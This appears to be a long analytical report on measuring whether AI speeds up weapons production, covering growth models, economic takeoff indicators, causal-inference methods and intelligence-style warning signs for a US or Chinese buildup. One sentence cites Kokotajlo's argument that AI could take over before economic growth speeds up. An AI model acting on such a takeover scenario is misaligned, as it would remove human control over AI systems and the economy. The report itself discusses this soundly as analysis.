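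The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* lets production methods change, for example by using cheaper, shorter-lived equipment, and gets doubling times of four to eight months before accounting for consumption. A coarser version of the original calculation gives doubling times of 1.8 years for Germany and 1.3 years for the United States. That version covers 18 countries but not China, which would matter most in an arms race with the United States.

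For weapons, the main weakness is coarse data. Each of the 398 industries takes its ratio of plant to output from one of about 70 broader groups, so the averages would hide a shortage of rocket-motor ovens, and the data omit qualification tests. The result is best read as a claim about the economy that supplies weapons plants. If full automation arrives, steel, machinery and power need not limit growth to a few percent a year. The series acknowledges that full automation may not happen, and argues that economists who expect slow growth are implicitly predicting that it won't.

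### Why the first doubling takes longer

Today's economy has the wrong mix of industries for such rapid growth. Machinery makes up about 1% of US output, compared with 17% in the fastest-growing mix, and the share of primary metals would have to rise elevenfold. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models the change using 71 industries, holding consumption and net exports at present levels. It tracks the output of utilities, mostly energy, because every industry needs energy and energy supply expands slowly.

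In this model, energy output takes 4.3 years to double at today's plant use and 2.4 years if every plant runs around the clock. Free labour would shorten the 4.3 years by only about two months. How intensively factories use their existing machines therefore matters far more than the price of robots, which makes the Census Bureau's emergency figures useful, though they are obscure. With construction delays and realistic saving, the first doubling takes four to five years even at emergency plant use, but the next is faster. For example, if the economy saves half its output and new plant takes six months to enter service, energy output doubles after 4.3 years and again 2.3 years later.

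A simpler model in the series shows how little the size of the initial investment matters. Investors put a share f of national output each year into a fully automated sector, which reinvests everything it makes and grows at the rate g. If k is the economy's ratio of capital to annual output, the new sector matches the old economy after

T = (1/g) · ln(1 + gk/f)

Because f is inside a logarithm, reducing it has a limited effect. Investing 13% of output, roughly what the United States now spends on physical capital, doubles total output in about five years, while investing 0.1% doubles it in about twelve.

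A military buildup could happen before the whole economy doubles. In the model, machinery and metals double within months because they start small and can draw resources from the rest of the economy. Defence capital goods are also small, at about 3% of US manufacturing shipments. The comparison somewhat overstates how fast weapons production could grow, because a machine shop can switch between customers more easily than an explosives plant can.

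The model implies that missile counts can be misleading. Under the turnpike theorem, a planner who wants the most of any one product in the distant future should first expand the industries that make capital goods, then switch to that product near the end. A government that expected war next year would order missiles now, but one planning for a war in eight years might buy machine tools, metals and power plants for most of that time while missile deliveries stayed flat.

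### Nordhaus's tests and the Takeoff Tracker

Economists have also looked for signs of explosive growth in national statistics. Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, defined the singularity as a point after which advances in computing and AI make economic growth accelerate sharply. William Nordhaus, a Nobel laureate, saw the ease of replacing labour with capital as the key question. He published a revised version in 2021 with six tests. One is whether capital and labour are good enough substitutes, which means an elasticity above 1. The others are whether five quantities are rising:

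- productivity growth
- capital's share of income
- the ratio of capital to output
- the share of capital that consists of information technology
- productivity growth that official accounts miss

He concluded that the singularity was not near. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum post on his paper, takes this to mean not before 2100, and notes that productivity growth was slowing, whereas the theory required it to speed up.

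In June 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) launched a set of regularly updated AI indicators. Its Takeoff Tracker, described in *Tracking the economic singularity*, keeps three of Nordhaus's tests: productivity growth, capital's share and the share of information capital. The lab dropped two others because good, timely data are hard to find. It also dropped the capital-output ratio because the direction of the effect is unclear. The ratio might rise at first, if machines accumulate before automation raises output much, but it would eventually fall as each machine produced more.

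The lab added measures such as energy use and real interest rates. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so lenders should demand a higher real interest rate. The table groups the 12 indicators by their readings in June 2026.

| Evidence of takeoff | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | capital's share of income; software and research as a share of private business assets |
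| Mild | computing and communications equipment as a share of business equipment; software as a share of software and research assets; growth in electricity generation |
| Neutral | growth in output, total factor productivity, labour productivity and primary energy use; the 10-year real interest rate; the network-adjusted capital share in electronics, and the highest in any industry |
| Contradictory | none |

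The lab sees no decisive evidence of takeoff. For each indicator, it fits a straight-line trend to data up to 2019, in most cases starting in 1997, and allows for deviations from the trend that persist for a while. It then simulates thousands of possible later values, assuming the trend stopped at its 2010 level. The evidence counts as strong if the latest one-year average is at or above the 95th percentile of the simulated values, mild if it is from the 80th percentile up to the 95th, contradictory if it is at or below the 20th, and neutral otherwise.

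Because the simulations hold the trend flat from 2010, an indicator can be rated "strong" even if its trend has not changed. A share that rose by a quarter of a percentage point a year before 2010 and has kept doing so is now four points higher, which may be enough for that rating. The lab chose this rule so that a persistent trend would count as evidence. Its notes on both "strong" indicators describe a continuing historical rise, so neither shows a break that began with modern AI.

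If nothing had changed since 2010, each of the 12 indicators would still have about a one in five chance of showing at least mild evidence, so we would expect two or three to show it by chance. Five do, but they aren't independent, because three of them measure software or computing equipment, and data centres also raise demand for electricity. The readings fit a boom in AI investment at least as well as they fit the start of automated production.

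### The network-adjusted capital share

The tracker's most relevant measure for weapons is probably the network-adjusted private capital share. It is the part of a product's price that ultimately goes to the owners of capital instead of to workers, counting every supplier along the chain. If k is the share of a product's price that goes directly to capital in the final plant, and a₁, a₂ and so on are the shares that pay for each input, the network-adjusted share n is

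n = k + a₁n₁ + a₂n₂ + …

where n₁, n₂ and so on are the inputs' own network-adjusted shares. At 100%, no part of the price goes to labour anywhere in the chain. The lab describes this as a full self-replication loop, in which machines make everything needed to make more of the same.

A hypothetical missile costs $100,000. The assembler pays $30,000 in wages and $50,000 for parts, and the remaining $20,000 goes to the owners of its plant. If 60% of the price of the parts ultimately goes to capital, capital receives $20,000 plus $30,000, so the network-adjusted share is 50% of the missile's price. If robots then replaced most of the assembly workers, and wages fell to $5,000 while the price stayed the same, capital would receive 90% of the value the assembler adds. The network-adjusted share would be only 75%, because people still make many of the parts.

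But the share measures payments, which can change for reasons other than automation. If a shortage let the original assembler charge $120,000 while its costs stayed the same, the extra $20,000 would be profit, and the share would rise from 50% to 58% with no added robots. This is likely in a buildup, when plants are full. The share can also understate automation in its late stages, if the few remaining workers are indispensable and their pay rises sharply.

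In June 2026 capital's share in electronics was flat or falling slightly, and the highest share in any industry was below a peak it had reached earlier this century. The rise in capital's overall share of income is therefore poor evidence that electronics production is getting closer to running without people.

### How late and how blurred

The tracker deliberately uses direct measures of economic impact and leaves out more speculative early signs, so it is likely to show changes late. Averaging over a year adds to the delay, because six months after a sudden jump in a monthly series, the average has risen by only half the jump. For military production, the measures would probably move in roughly the following order.

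| Measure | When it would move | What else could move it |
|---|---|---|
| Defence orders | before output, with figures about four weeks after each month ends | budget timing, a single large ship or aircraft contract |
| Lead times and input prices | once suppliers are full | data centres, tariffs, material shortages |
| Plant use | as factories add shifts | any surge in demand |
| Machinery and metals output | before weapons output, if the government expands plant first | civilian investment |
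| Defence shipments | as weapons leave the factories | price rises, a different mix of weapons |
| Electricity generation | as automated industry expands, over several years | data centres, weather |
| Network-adjusted capital share | after automation has spread through the suppliers | profits from shortages |
| Growth in output and productivity | last | the business cycle |

The network-adjusted share for a specific weapon would be available even later, because calculating it requires detailed input-output tables. As of August 2026, the newest detailed US tables covered 2017.

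Kokotajlo, who expects AI to change the world quickly, argues in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* that overall economic growth is overrated as a measure of AI progress and that AI could take over before growth speeds up. A weapons buildup could also be well under way before growth speeds up, because weapons are a small part of the economy. If US shipments of defence capital goods doubled within a year and everything else stayed the same, total manufacturing shipments would rise by about 3%, compared with their actual rise of 9% between May 2025 and June 2026.

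## Separating AI's effect from other causes

If US missile shipments doubled within a year, AI could have caused all, some, or none of the increase. AI's effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without AI, all else equal. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so analysts have to estimate it from similar work done without AI.

### Rival causes and the data that would expose them

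At least seven other causes could shorten a weapon's timeline, or appear to.

| Cause | Why the timeline looks shorter | Data that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| More money | the programme buys more engineers, shifts, machines and test units | spending, staff and overtime for each programme, adjusted for prices |
| Procurement reform | officials decide sooner or drop steps | dates of every request, approval and contract |
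| Lower requirements | the weapon has less to do or fewer tests to pass | every version of the requirement and test plan, with dates |
| Simpler product | engineers have fewer new parts to design and prove | share of engineering hours spent on new parts, machine hours per unit |
| New firms | they have no old plant, software or habits to work around | results for new firms without the AI and for old firms with it |
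| 3D printing | printers replace tooling, machining and some assembly | the process used for each part, and times for printed parts that people designed |
| Selective reporting | slow projects stay out of sight | a list, fixed in advance, of every project that used the AI |

These causes often occur together. Aires Tide combined AI design with 3D printing, and Anduril is a new firm with a simple product and a large state grant. An analyst who adjusts for only one cause may still credit AI with the effect of another.

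Procurement reform is especially hard to rule out as a cause of shorter timelines because it arrived at about the same time as capable AI. A presidential order in April 2025 called for faster weapons buying. In November the defence secretary issued memoranda on how the Pentagon buys weapons and sets requirements, as part of a new Acquisition Transformation Strategy. GAO reports that the Pentagon struggled to carry out earlier reforms that also aimed at speed, so the new ones may achieve little, but that shouldn't be assumed in advance.

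The reforms cover only military work, so civilian work can serve as a comparison. Suppose a company makes engines for missiles and for small civilian aircraft, and gives both teams the same AI tools. If development time falls by a third for the missile engines but only a tenth for the civilian ones, reform or military money probably explains much of the difference. If it falls by a third for both, neither reform nor military money is a good explanation for the drop.

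Reform can also change the mix of programmes in an average. According to GAO, the Pentagon is using its five-year fast-track route more and plans to spend at least $49 billion on 23 of the costliest programmes on that route. This shift could lower the average recorded duration across all programmes even if engineers worked no faster.

Spending data have a different weakness in that officials may treat the spending itself as success. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) describes this habit, using the Army's augmented-reality headset as an example. The programme produced nearly 10,000 units of the first two versions, which would look like a production success in a count of units built, but they don't meet soldiers' needs and will go into storage.

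Selective reporting can make AI appear to speed up projects when it has no effect. Suppose 20 similar projects, none affected by AI, have normally distributed durations with a mean of 30 months and a standard deviation of six months. The quickest will typically take about 19 months. A vendor that publicised only that project could truthfully report that it finished 11 months sooner than average.

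### Randomised access

The most reliable comparison comes from randomly assigning who may use the AI. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) explains that random assignment lets researchers interpret the difference in results as the tool's effect. In a large enough trial, chance makes the groups similar in skill, funding and motivation. Laboratory trials isolate the effect well but are often unrealistic, while workplace trials show what people do in their ordinary jobs.

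Companies can run such trials without withholding a useful tool for long. In early 2024 the Chinese online retailer Alibaba randomly gave some of its 5,940 new customer-service agents an AI assistant for four weeks. It gave the assistant to all its agents the day after the trial ended, according to *Generative AI in Action* (2026).

A defence ministry buys too few types of weapon to randomise whole programmes, but manufacturers make many smaller design changes that could be randomised instead. Suppose an accepted change to a missile takes nine months on average, with a standard deviation of three months. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% reduction in that time at the usual 5% significance level, a manufacturer would need about 44 changes made with the AI and 44 without it.

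The two groups can still affect each other. If AI helps one team finish its designs early, that team may fill the test range and delay the other. The trial would then show a large gap even if the total number of approved changes did not rise. The manufacturer should also report how many changes it completes each month across both groups.

### Introducing the tools in stages

Many companies won't randomise but do introduce a tool in one team or plant at a time. An analyst can then use a difference-in-differences calculation, which compares the change among adopters with the change among those that have not adopted. Suppose plants that adopt AI cut their average design-to-first-article time from 30 months to 20. Over the same period, similar plants without AI go from 30 months to 25. The estimated effect, in months, is

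(20 − 30) − (25 − 30) = −5

Adopters shortened their timelines by ten months, but AI saved only five of those. Timelines also fell by five months without AI, perhaps because of procurement reform or faster computers.

The calculation assumes that without AI both groups' timelines would have changed by the same amount, so the adopters would also have reached 25 months. Economists call this the parallel trends assumption. Analysts can't test it directly, but they can check whether the two groups' timelines changed at the same rate in the years before adoption. If the eventual adopters were already improving faster, the estimate of five months is probably too high.

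Early adopters may well violate the assumption. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 22.8% of manufacturing plants used at least some AI in 2021, based on a Census Bureau survey of about 28,500 plants. Larger plants and those with more structured management of production were more likely to use it. These plants might have cut their time to 22 months without AI, in which case AI saved only two months.

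A manager may also buy AI after an unusually slow project, when the next one would probably have been quicker anyway, so comparing the two projects exaggerates AI's effect. Unrecorded AI use makes the effect look smaller, because engineers in the comparison group who use AI through personal accounts speed up that group as well.

When the groups start from different levels, the estimate of AI's effect depends on whether savings are measured in months or percentages. Suppose the plants without AI had gone from 48 months to 40, while the adopters went from 30 to 20. If the adopters would have saved the same eight months without AI, they would have reached 22 months, so AI saved two. If they would have saved the same percentage, they would have reached 25 months, so AI saved five. An analyst should choose the unit before seeing the results, ideally by checking whether the two groups' timelines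 had previously changed by the same number of months or the same percentage.

Staged introductions can also mislead when AI's benefit grows with experience. Suppose one plant adopts AI in 2026, and its project time falls from 30 months to 25 that year and 20 the next. A second plant adopts AI in 2027, and its project time falls from 30 months to 25. Between 2026 and 2027 both plants improve by five months, so comparing them shows no effect, although AI caused all the improvement. Comparing new adopters only with plants that have not yet adopted AI avoids this problem.

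### Matching whole programmes

For complete weapons, matching may be the only practical method. An analyst pairs each programme that uses AI with a similar one that doesn't, matched on product, share of new parts, funding, contractor and starting date. GAO's 2026 assessment covers 104 of the Pentagon's most expensive programmes, but they range from a torpedo to aircraft carriers, which leaves few close matches. Matching also can't adjust for things that nobody recorded, such as an unusually good chief engineer.

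An older programme's engineers certainly had no modern AI, but the programme also began before the reforms of November 2025 and the recent rise in orders. Comparing a newer programme with it would therefore attribute to AI any time those changes saved.

A useful check is to look for an improvement that AI could not have caused. If a rocket motor plant's records show that an unchanged propellant now cures 20% faster in the same ovens, the plant has probably changed how it records time, which might also explain some of its other time savings.

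### Studies of AI in engineering

There are few controlled studies of AI in mechanical, electronic or manufacturing engineering. Most of those from 2025 and 2026 measure ideas, choices or performance on short tasks, and there seems to be no published trial that measures the time to an accepted physical product.

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) is among the trials closest to hardware. Anthropic randomly divided eight of its employees, none with much robotics experience, into two teams and asked them to program a four-legged robot to fetch a beach ball. Only one team could use Claude, the company's own AI model. On the tasks both teams completed, the team with Claude took about half as long.

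The experiment had only two teams and lasted one day, so one mistake could account for much of the difference between them. The team without Claude believed incorrect information it found online and ruled out the easiest way to connect to the robot, until the organisers gave it a hint. All the participants used Claude every day at work, and Anthropic acknowledges that the gap would probably be smaller among people less used to AI.

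In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) had a newer Claude model attempt the programming tasks almost alone. It completed four of them in under ten minutes, compared with 181 minutes for the original team with Claude and 361 for the team without. The study had no new control group, but ordinary variation between teams is unlikely to explain a 19-fold difference. The connection and programming work became much faster, but the final physical task remained unsolved because the model still couldn't make the robot move the ball precisely enough to bring it back.

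*Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (Stewart, Anise et al., 2026) reports a larger trial in digital design, with 50 product designers and 50 product managers. Participants attempted three tasks with or without Figma Make, which builds prototypes from written instructions. Among those who completed the tasks, people with the tool took about 20% less time, and product managers gained more than designers. The researchers work for Figma, which makes the tool. Counting only people who finished could also bias the result. If the tool helped slow participants finish instead of giving up, their long times would count only in the AI group, and the 20% figure would understate the benefit.

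Other experiments are relevant to engineering but answer different questions:

- *Exploring the Potential of Metacognitive Support Agents for Human-AI Co-Creation* (2025) involved 20 mechanical designers using software that generates shapes for parts. It tested ways of supporting people who use such software, so it can't show how much time the software saves.
- *Ceci N'est Pas un Drone* (2025) found that engineers choose differently among AI-generated designs depending on whether they see pictures or performance figures.
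- *An Empirical Study Measuring the Effects of Generative AI* gave some of 60 engineering students AI help in identifying the constraints on a campus redevelopment. They identified significantly more than the others, and later produced more ideas related to environmental sustainability without AI.
- *The Impact of Real-Time Additive Manufacturing Feedback and Design Cognition Style* (2026) examines how AI estimates of 3D-printing time affect students' designs, but it is still a work in progress.

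Evidence from factories covers far more workplaces but is older. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary study, uses Census Bureau data for 2017 and 2021, before the spread of today's generative AI. Manufacturers that introduced industrial AI became less productive at first and gained only later. In the meantime, they held more unfinished work, bought more robots and cut jobs. By Little's law, more unfinished work at the same rate of output means each product takes longer to complete.

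A one-year evaluation could therefore show that AI slowed a missile plant down, even if the plant would have benefited by the third year. McElheran told MIT Sloan that the necessary changes cause friction "particularly for established firms". The later gains are averaged over only the plants that got through the early losses, so they may overstate what a typical plant should expect.

### Software, where activity outran output

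Software provides better evidence because programmers' tools automatically record each step. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They compared each developer's activity before and after adopting an AI tool with that of a similarly active developer one year earlier. They also applied the same method to coding tools that don't use AI, to check that they weren't merely detecting developers who had become busier.

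With all the AI tools combined, developers recorded 180% more commits (saved sets of code changes), worked on 50% more projects, and released only 30% more finished versions. Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity*, notes that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for the most autonomous tools, which can't release software themselves. It is fairer to compare the 30% rise in releases with the rise in commits without those tools, which was still much larger, at about 140%.

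Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to work that people still do, such as reviewing code and preparing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and this human effort, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use. The number of new apps also rose in major app marketplaces, but total use of new apps did not. Demirer and colleagues warn that their figures may not apply outside software. In missile production, released drawings correspond roughly to commits, and accepted missiles to releases. A missile needs far more physical work after design than an app does, so the gap could well be wider.

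A raw before-and-after comparison can overstate AI's effect. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had set a target in June 2025 of doubling the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) per engineer. The average rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. The paper compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of colleagues in the same months, and its preferred estimate of AI's effect is a factor of 1.46.

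Early adopters were already much more productive than other developers before they used AI, so a simple comparison of users and non-users would have greatly overstated AI's effect. In the baseline model, adoption raised output by an average of 42%. When He and colleagues compared adopters only with developers who had not yet adopted, the estimates fell to 14% and 18%, and neither was statistically significant at the 5% level. They think these stricter methods understate an effect that grows with use, because AI use and the company's overall output rose steeply at the same time.

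They also tested whether they could attribute part of the gain to particular AI models, and concluded that they couldn't, because an invented model release in August 2025 appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones. A weapons analyst could run the same test by pretending that a factory installed its AI six months earlier than it did.

The gain was 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and 12% in older ones, though the 12% could be due to chance. If the same pattern holds for hardware, quick results at a new firm will overstate what the same AI could do in a plant with decades-old machines and records.

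The extra code also doubled the number of changes each reviewer had to handle. The share of changes reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes, but He and colleagues caution that this is a crude measure of quality. An arms manufacturer that set its engineers a target for released drawings could similarly increase the burden on its inspectors and test ranges.

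### Felt and measured speed

People can badly misjudge how much time AI saves them. In early 2025 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced software developers and 246 tasks. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster.

That result is out of date because the tools have improved a great deal. In a follow-up, METR (2026) estimated that developers from the original trial took 18% less time with AI and newly recruited ones 4% less, though both margins of error include no saving. METR thinks the true saving could be much larger, because some developers declined to take part or withheld tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. Missile makers are therefore more likely to get a reliable comparison if they run trials soon, while their engineers are still willing to work without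 AI.

Self-reports remain much higher. The median respondent to a May survey by METR (2026) estimated that AI had made them three times as fast. METR sees reasons to doubt the size of these estimates. Its own staff, who knew about the earlier gap, reported a smaller change in the value of their work than any other group.

*AI Goes Mainstream on the Factory Floor* (Turlica, 2026) describes a survey of maintenance teams in which 75% reported measurable value from AI in less than six months. Yet 79% of teams had as much unplanned downtime as a year earlier, or more. Downtime might have been even worse without AI, but the survey figures include no comparison group to test this.

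### The withdrawn materials paper

A convincing research design is worthless if the data aren't real. In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), released *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. The paper seemed to provide the evidence that studies of physical engineering lack. It described a large US company that gave 1,018 scientists an AI tool for discovering materials, with teams receiving it in random order. According to the paper, scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more new product prototypes.

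In May 2025, after an internal review, MIT said it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". It did not publish the review, citing privacy law, but it asked for the paper to be withdrawn from public discussion and said that Toner-Rodgers was no longer at the university. The paper's figures should therefore not be used in any estimate of AI's effect.

Prominent economists praised the paper and newspapers reported its results before it was withdrawn. The paper did not name the company, so readers could not ask the company whether the experiment had taken place. Confidentiality can be legitimate, and He and colleagues don't name their company either. But an independent auditor could confirm that an unnamed company exists and check a sample of the reported dates against contracts, test logs and delivery receipts.

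### What a credible claim should publish

Wang's proposals for chip design offer a starting point. Each piece of evidence would come with the requirement it addresses, the exact version of the design, the method, the assumptions, the result and the name of whoever produced it. Wang treats the authenticity of a record and the quality of the test as separate questions, because a genuine record can document a weak test. For a claim that AI shortened a weapon's timeline, the minimum record should include:

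- the dates of the fixed requirement, design release, first article and full approval, and of every change to the requirement
- the AI system and version, the tasks it performed and the date each team received it
- the comparison group, the reason for choosing it, and its results both during the period and for several years before
- every project that used the AI, including cancelled ones
- spending, staff, manufacturing processes and the share of new parts, for both groups
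- tests passed, failed and waived, with the pass marks
- accepted units per month and serious defects found later in service
- the estimated effect with its margin of error, and the plan of analysis written before the results were known
- who paid for the study, and who checked the data against original records

Military secrecy will keep some of this evidence out of public view. A manufacturer could still publish durations and output as ratios to those of an earlier product, leave out the weapon's performance, and let a cleared auditor such as the GAO examine the full record.

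## Watching for the signals before a buildup

An auditor may see a programme's full record only years after the work began. A government that wants to know whether a rival can now build missiles much faster has to judge earlier, from partial evidence. Intelligence analysts have the same problem when they try to predict an attack. Their methods for using early signs, which they call indicators, can be adapted to factories.

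### How analysts use indicators

In about 1948, US intelligence agencies began compiling lists of things the Soviet Union might do before starting a war. Analysts learned not to expect warning from the lists alone. Even a major crisis involves only some of the listed actions, and observers detect only some of those. The timing also varies. Troops often move to a border only days before an attack, but some of the Soviet units that invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968 had moved there in early May, three months ahead.

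Analysts eventually dropped very slow preparations, such as a programme to build many submarines, from most lists because they are weak evidence that an attack is near, but an observer of industry needs to track these slow preparations. The CIA's guide for analysts, *Anticipating Strategic-Level Surprise* (2013), separates sudden attacks and collapses from transformations that gather pace over years or decades, including industrial revolutions. It warns that traditional intelligence sources help least with such transformations, and recommends outside opinions and new kinds of data. Factory statistics and building permits are data of this kind.

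An observer should write down the competing explanations before looking at the evidence. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, devised a procedure for this called *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*. Analysts with different perspectives brainstorm the possible explanations, list the evidence for and against each, and enter everything in a matrix. They then look for the evidence with the highest diagnosticity, Heuer's term for how well evidence distinguishes between the explanations. Dhami et al. (2019) explain that the procedure is meant to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. The procedure can't help analysts who never thought of the correct explanation.

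A simple matrix for AI and weapons production might look like this.

| Sign | AI speeds up design and production | AI speeds up design only | Spending surge, no AI effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| More new designs | expected | expected | possible |
| More machine-tool orders | expected | unlikely | expected |
| Longer waits for test slots | possible | expected | expected |
| More accepted output from the same equipment and shifts | expected | unlikely | unlikely |

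Machine-tool orders rise early, but the rise could come from AI or from ordinary spending. Measuring accepted output from unchanged equipment is a good way to tell the two apart, but the evidence comes late and few outsiders can see it. Most indicators involve some version of this trade-off.

*Indicators or Signposts of Change*, a summary of a technique that intelligence analysts use, recommends listing the expected signs of each hypothesis separately and reviewing the lists regularly. People who disagree about a rival's factories can then argue about an agreed list instead of each other's judgement. Specific thresholds also help, because observers can check whether the median lead time was below 12 months for two quarters in a row more easily than they can agree on whether lead times have fallen "sharply". The list should also have a category for contradictory evidence, as the Stanford Digital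 Economy Lab's tracker does.

The observer also has to record misses and false alarms. The CIA guide lists fear of crying wolf and pressure to agree on a clean story among the reasons analysts hold back warnings. State of AI's *Why we were wrong about humanoids* is a rare public example of such a record. The investor-run report had misjudged funding for humanoid robots, which rose from $1.4 billion in 2024 to roughly $3 billion in 2025. It now tracks whether customers renew their contracts, how much they use the robots and how often people have to intervene, because a company can't improve those figures just by raising more money.

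Each entry in the record should give both the date of the event and the date it was reported. If a supplier sped up its line in March and announced it in September, an observer who recorded only the announcement date might credit the speedup to an AI system installed in June.

### Early, visible and hard to fake

Proactive Worldwide (2019), a business-intelligence consultancy, ranks indicators by timeliness on a scale that starts with signs visible less than a week before the event. A buildup needs a longer scale. The lead times below are rough judgements based on how long typical programmes and plants take to complete.

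| Measure | Lead before volume deliveries | United States | China | Difficulty of faking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programme reports | two to ten years | detailed and public | few | low, because officials choose what to report |
| Permits | one to three years | mostly public | some for civilian plants | moderate |
| Power connections | one to three years | partly public | mainly visible from above | high once the plant draws power |
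| Machine-tool and robot orders | one to two years | national totals | national totals | moderate, because buyers can cancel |
| Satellite images of plants | one to two years | good | good | moderate, because a building may be empty |
| Hiring | six months to two years | adverts and company statements | adverts, mainly from civilian firms | low for adverts, high for payrolls |
| Test notices | months to several years | good over the sea | partial | moderate |
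| Deliveries | none | partial | very limited | high with the buyer's acceptance records |

Programme reports give the longest warning, but GAO found that the headline date can stay the same while earlier steps slip. An observer should therefore follow the intermediate dates, such as the next flight test or the production decision.

A permit application often describes a plant's equipment as well as its building, and a request for a power connection includes how much electricity the plant will need. Companies sometimes apply at several sites and build at only one, so counting applications would exaggerate the buildup. Approved connections and paid-for transformers are better evidence.

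Orders for specialised machines are more informative than orders for general ones. A carmaker, a data-centre supplier and a missile plant may all buy the same lathe, but few civilian companies need a large mixer for rocket propellant. Reducers for robot joints fall in between, because many kinds of automation use them.

Job adverts cost little to post and may describe plans that never happen. The number of workers relative to output is a more useful signal. Denain and Rivière estimate that producing 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's Texas plant, built by roughly 40,000 construction workers and run by 40,000 to 120,000 people, or 2,000 to 6,000 per factory. If one of these factories reached full output with 500 operating staff, that would be good evidence of automation, unless the company had moved the work to its suppliers.

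Satellites can measure a new building's floor area, which gives a rough upper limit on its capacity. Denain and Rivière estimate that a plant can make about 0.09 humanoids a year per square foot, close to a car factory's 0.1 vehicles, so a building of one million square feet could produce about 90,000 humanoids a year. Actual output may be far lower. Their figure comes from RoboFab, a 70,000-square-foot plant run by the US robot maker Agility. The plant has a stated target of 10,000 robots a year but currently makes 150 to 500, and it would look much the same from above at either rate.

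Satellite images can also fail to show any sign of a production increase. Ukraine's makers of small piloted drones started in artisan workshops and grew to produce more than 2 million drones a year. A company that converts an old factory, as Hadrian did, changes little on the outside of the building. Rocket-motor plants are easier to recognise because their owners space the buildings apart and put earth banks between them in case of an explosion.

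Before a missile test over the sea, governments usually warn pilots and ships to stay out of the area. These notices show how often a country plans to test, and the interval between them may shorten if engineers analyse each flight faster. They don't show whether the missile worked, and a postponed test can produce several notices.

Deliveries come too late to give much warning, but observers need them to check everything else. Serial numbers can help when the buyer publishes nothing. In the Second World War, Allied statisticians estimated German tank production from the numbers on captured tanks. If a factory numbers its missiles from 1 upward, and an observer finds k of them at random with m as the highest number, an estimate of the total is

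N = m + m/k − 1

If analysts examine five missiles and the highest serial number is 240, they would estimate that 287 were built. The method fails if the manufacturer skips or scrambles serial numbers, and in peacetime there may be no missiles to examine.

### Combining the signs

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is really compressing weapons production in a particular country. A sign then appears that is three times likelier if the compression is real than if it isn't. Bayes' theorem gives the new probability most simply in odds:

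new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. A sign that triples the odds raises them to 3 to 9, or 25%. A second independent sign of the same strength raises them to 9 to 9, or 50%.

The figure is only 25% because real compression is assumed to be rare. Suppose the sign appears in 60% of real cases and 20% of the others. In 100 countries like this one, ten would have real compression, and six of those would show the sign. Of the other 90, 18 would also show it. An observer who raised the alarm every time the sign appeared would be right in only six of 24 cases and would soon lose the government's attention, even though the sign was useful.

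The result also depends on likelihood ratios that nobody has measured. With a ratio of 2 for each sign, two independent signs raise the probability from 10% to 31%. With a ratio of 5, they raise it to 74%. A record of past alarms would eventually narrow this range.

Multiplying the likelihood ratios is correct only if, once we know whether the compression is real, seeing one sign doesn't change the chance of seeing the other. Two reports from one firm don't meet this condition. Suppose a manager at a missile maker announces in January that AI has halved the firm's production time, and a trade magazine interviews the same manager in March. After the announcement, the interview was likely to repeat the claim whether or not it was true, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the probability that the compression is real stays at about 25%.

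Two effects of the same spending surge are not independent evidence, even if different organisations report them. Suppose the compression has a 10% prior probability, and a surge happens in 60% of cases when it is real and 20% when it isn't. Machine-tool orders and hiring both rise when there is a surge, and only then. Each sign alone has a likelihood ratio of 3, but because they always appear together, seeing both also has a ratio of 3. That raises the probability to 25%, while an observer who multiplied the ratios would get 50%. If the government would have spent the money with or without better AI, neither sign is evidence of compression and the probability should stay at 10%.

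Most pairs of signals overlap only partly. If hiring still has a likelihood ratio of 1.2 after the observer has allowed for the machine-tool orders, it raises the probability from 25% to 29%. Observers can check for overlap by asking whether one budget, company or journalist could have produced both signals. More motors per oven at an audited plant and shorter robot set-up times in an outside laboratory's trial would be a much better pair than hiring and machine-tool orders, because they are less likely to share a source.

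### What observers can see in the United States and China

The United States publishes weapons budgets, contract awards and yearly reviews of major programmes, and its listed arms makers report revenue and investment every quarter. But companies rarely publish labour hours or test failures, and private firms such as Anduril can decline to say how many aircraft they have built.

China's civilian industry is much easier to follow than its arms industry. CSIS's *Is China Leading the Robotics Revolution?* reports 295,000 new industrial robots in China in 2024. The International Federation of Robotics gives 354,000 for 2025, a rise of 20%. Those totals don't show how many robots went to plants that make missiles. CSIS also puts China at 166 robots per 10,000 workers, compared with 1,220 in South Korea, so many Chinese factories may have little automation despite the large national total.

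Orders placed with foreign suppliers are another signal. Japan's machine-tool builders, for example, publish their monthly orders from China. These figures become less useful as Chinese factories buy more machines at home, because a fall in imports could mean that China's own machine makers have improved.

Satellites narrow the gap between the two countries. In 2021 independent researchers used commercial satellite images to find more than 100 missile silos under construction near Yumen in western China. The images couldn't show how many of the silos would hold missiles or how quickly a factory could make the missiles.

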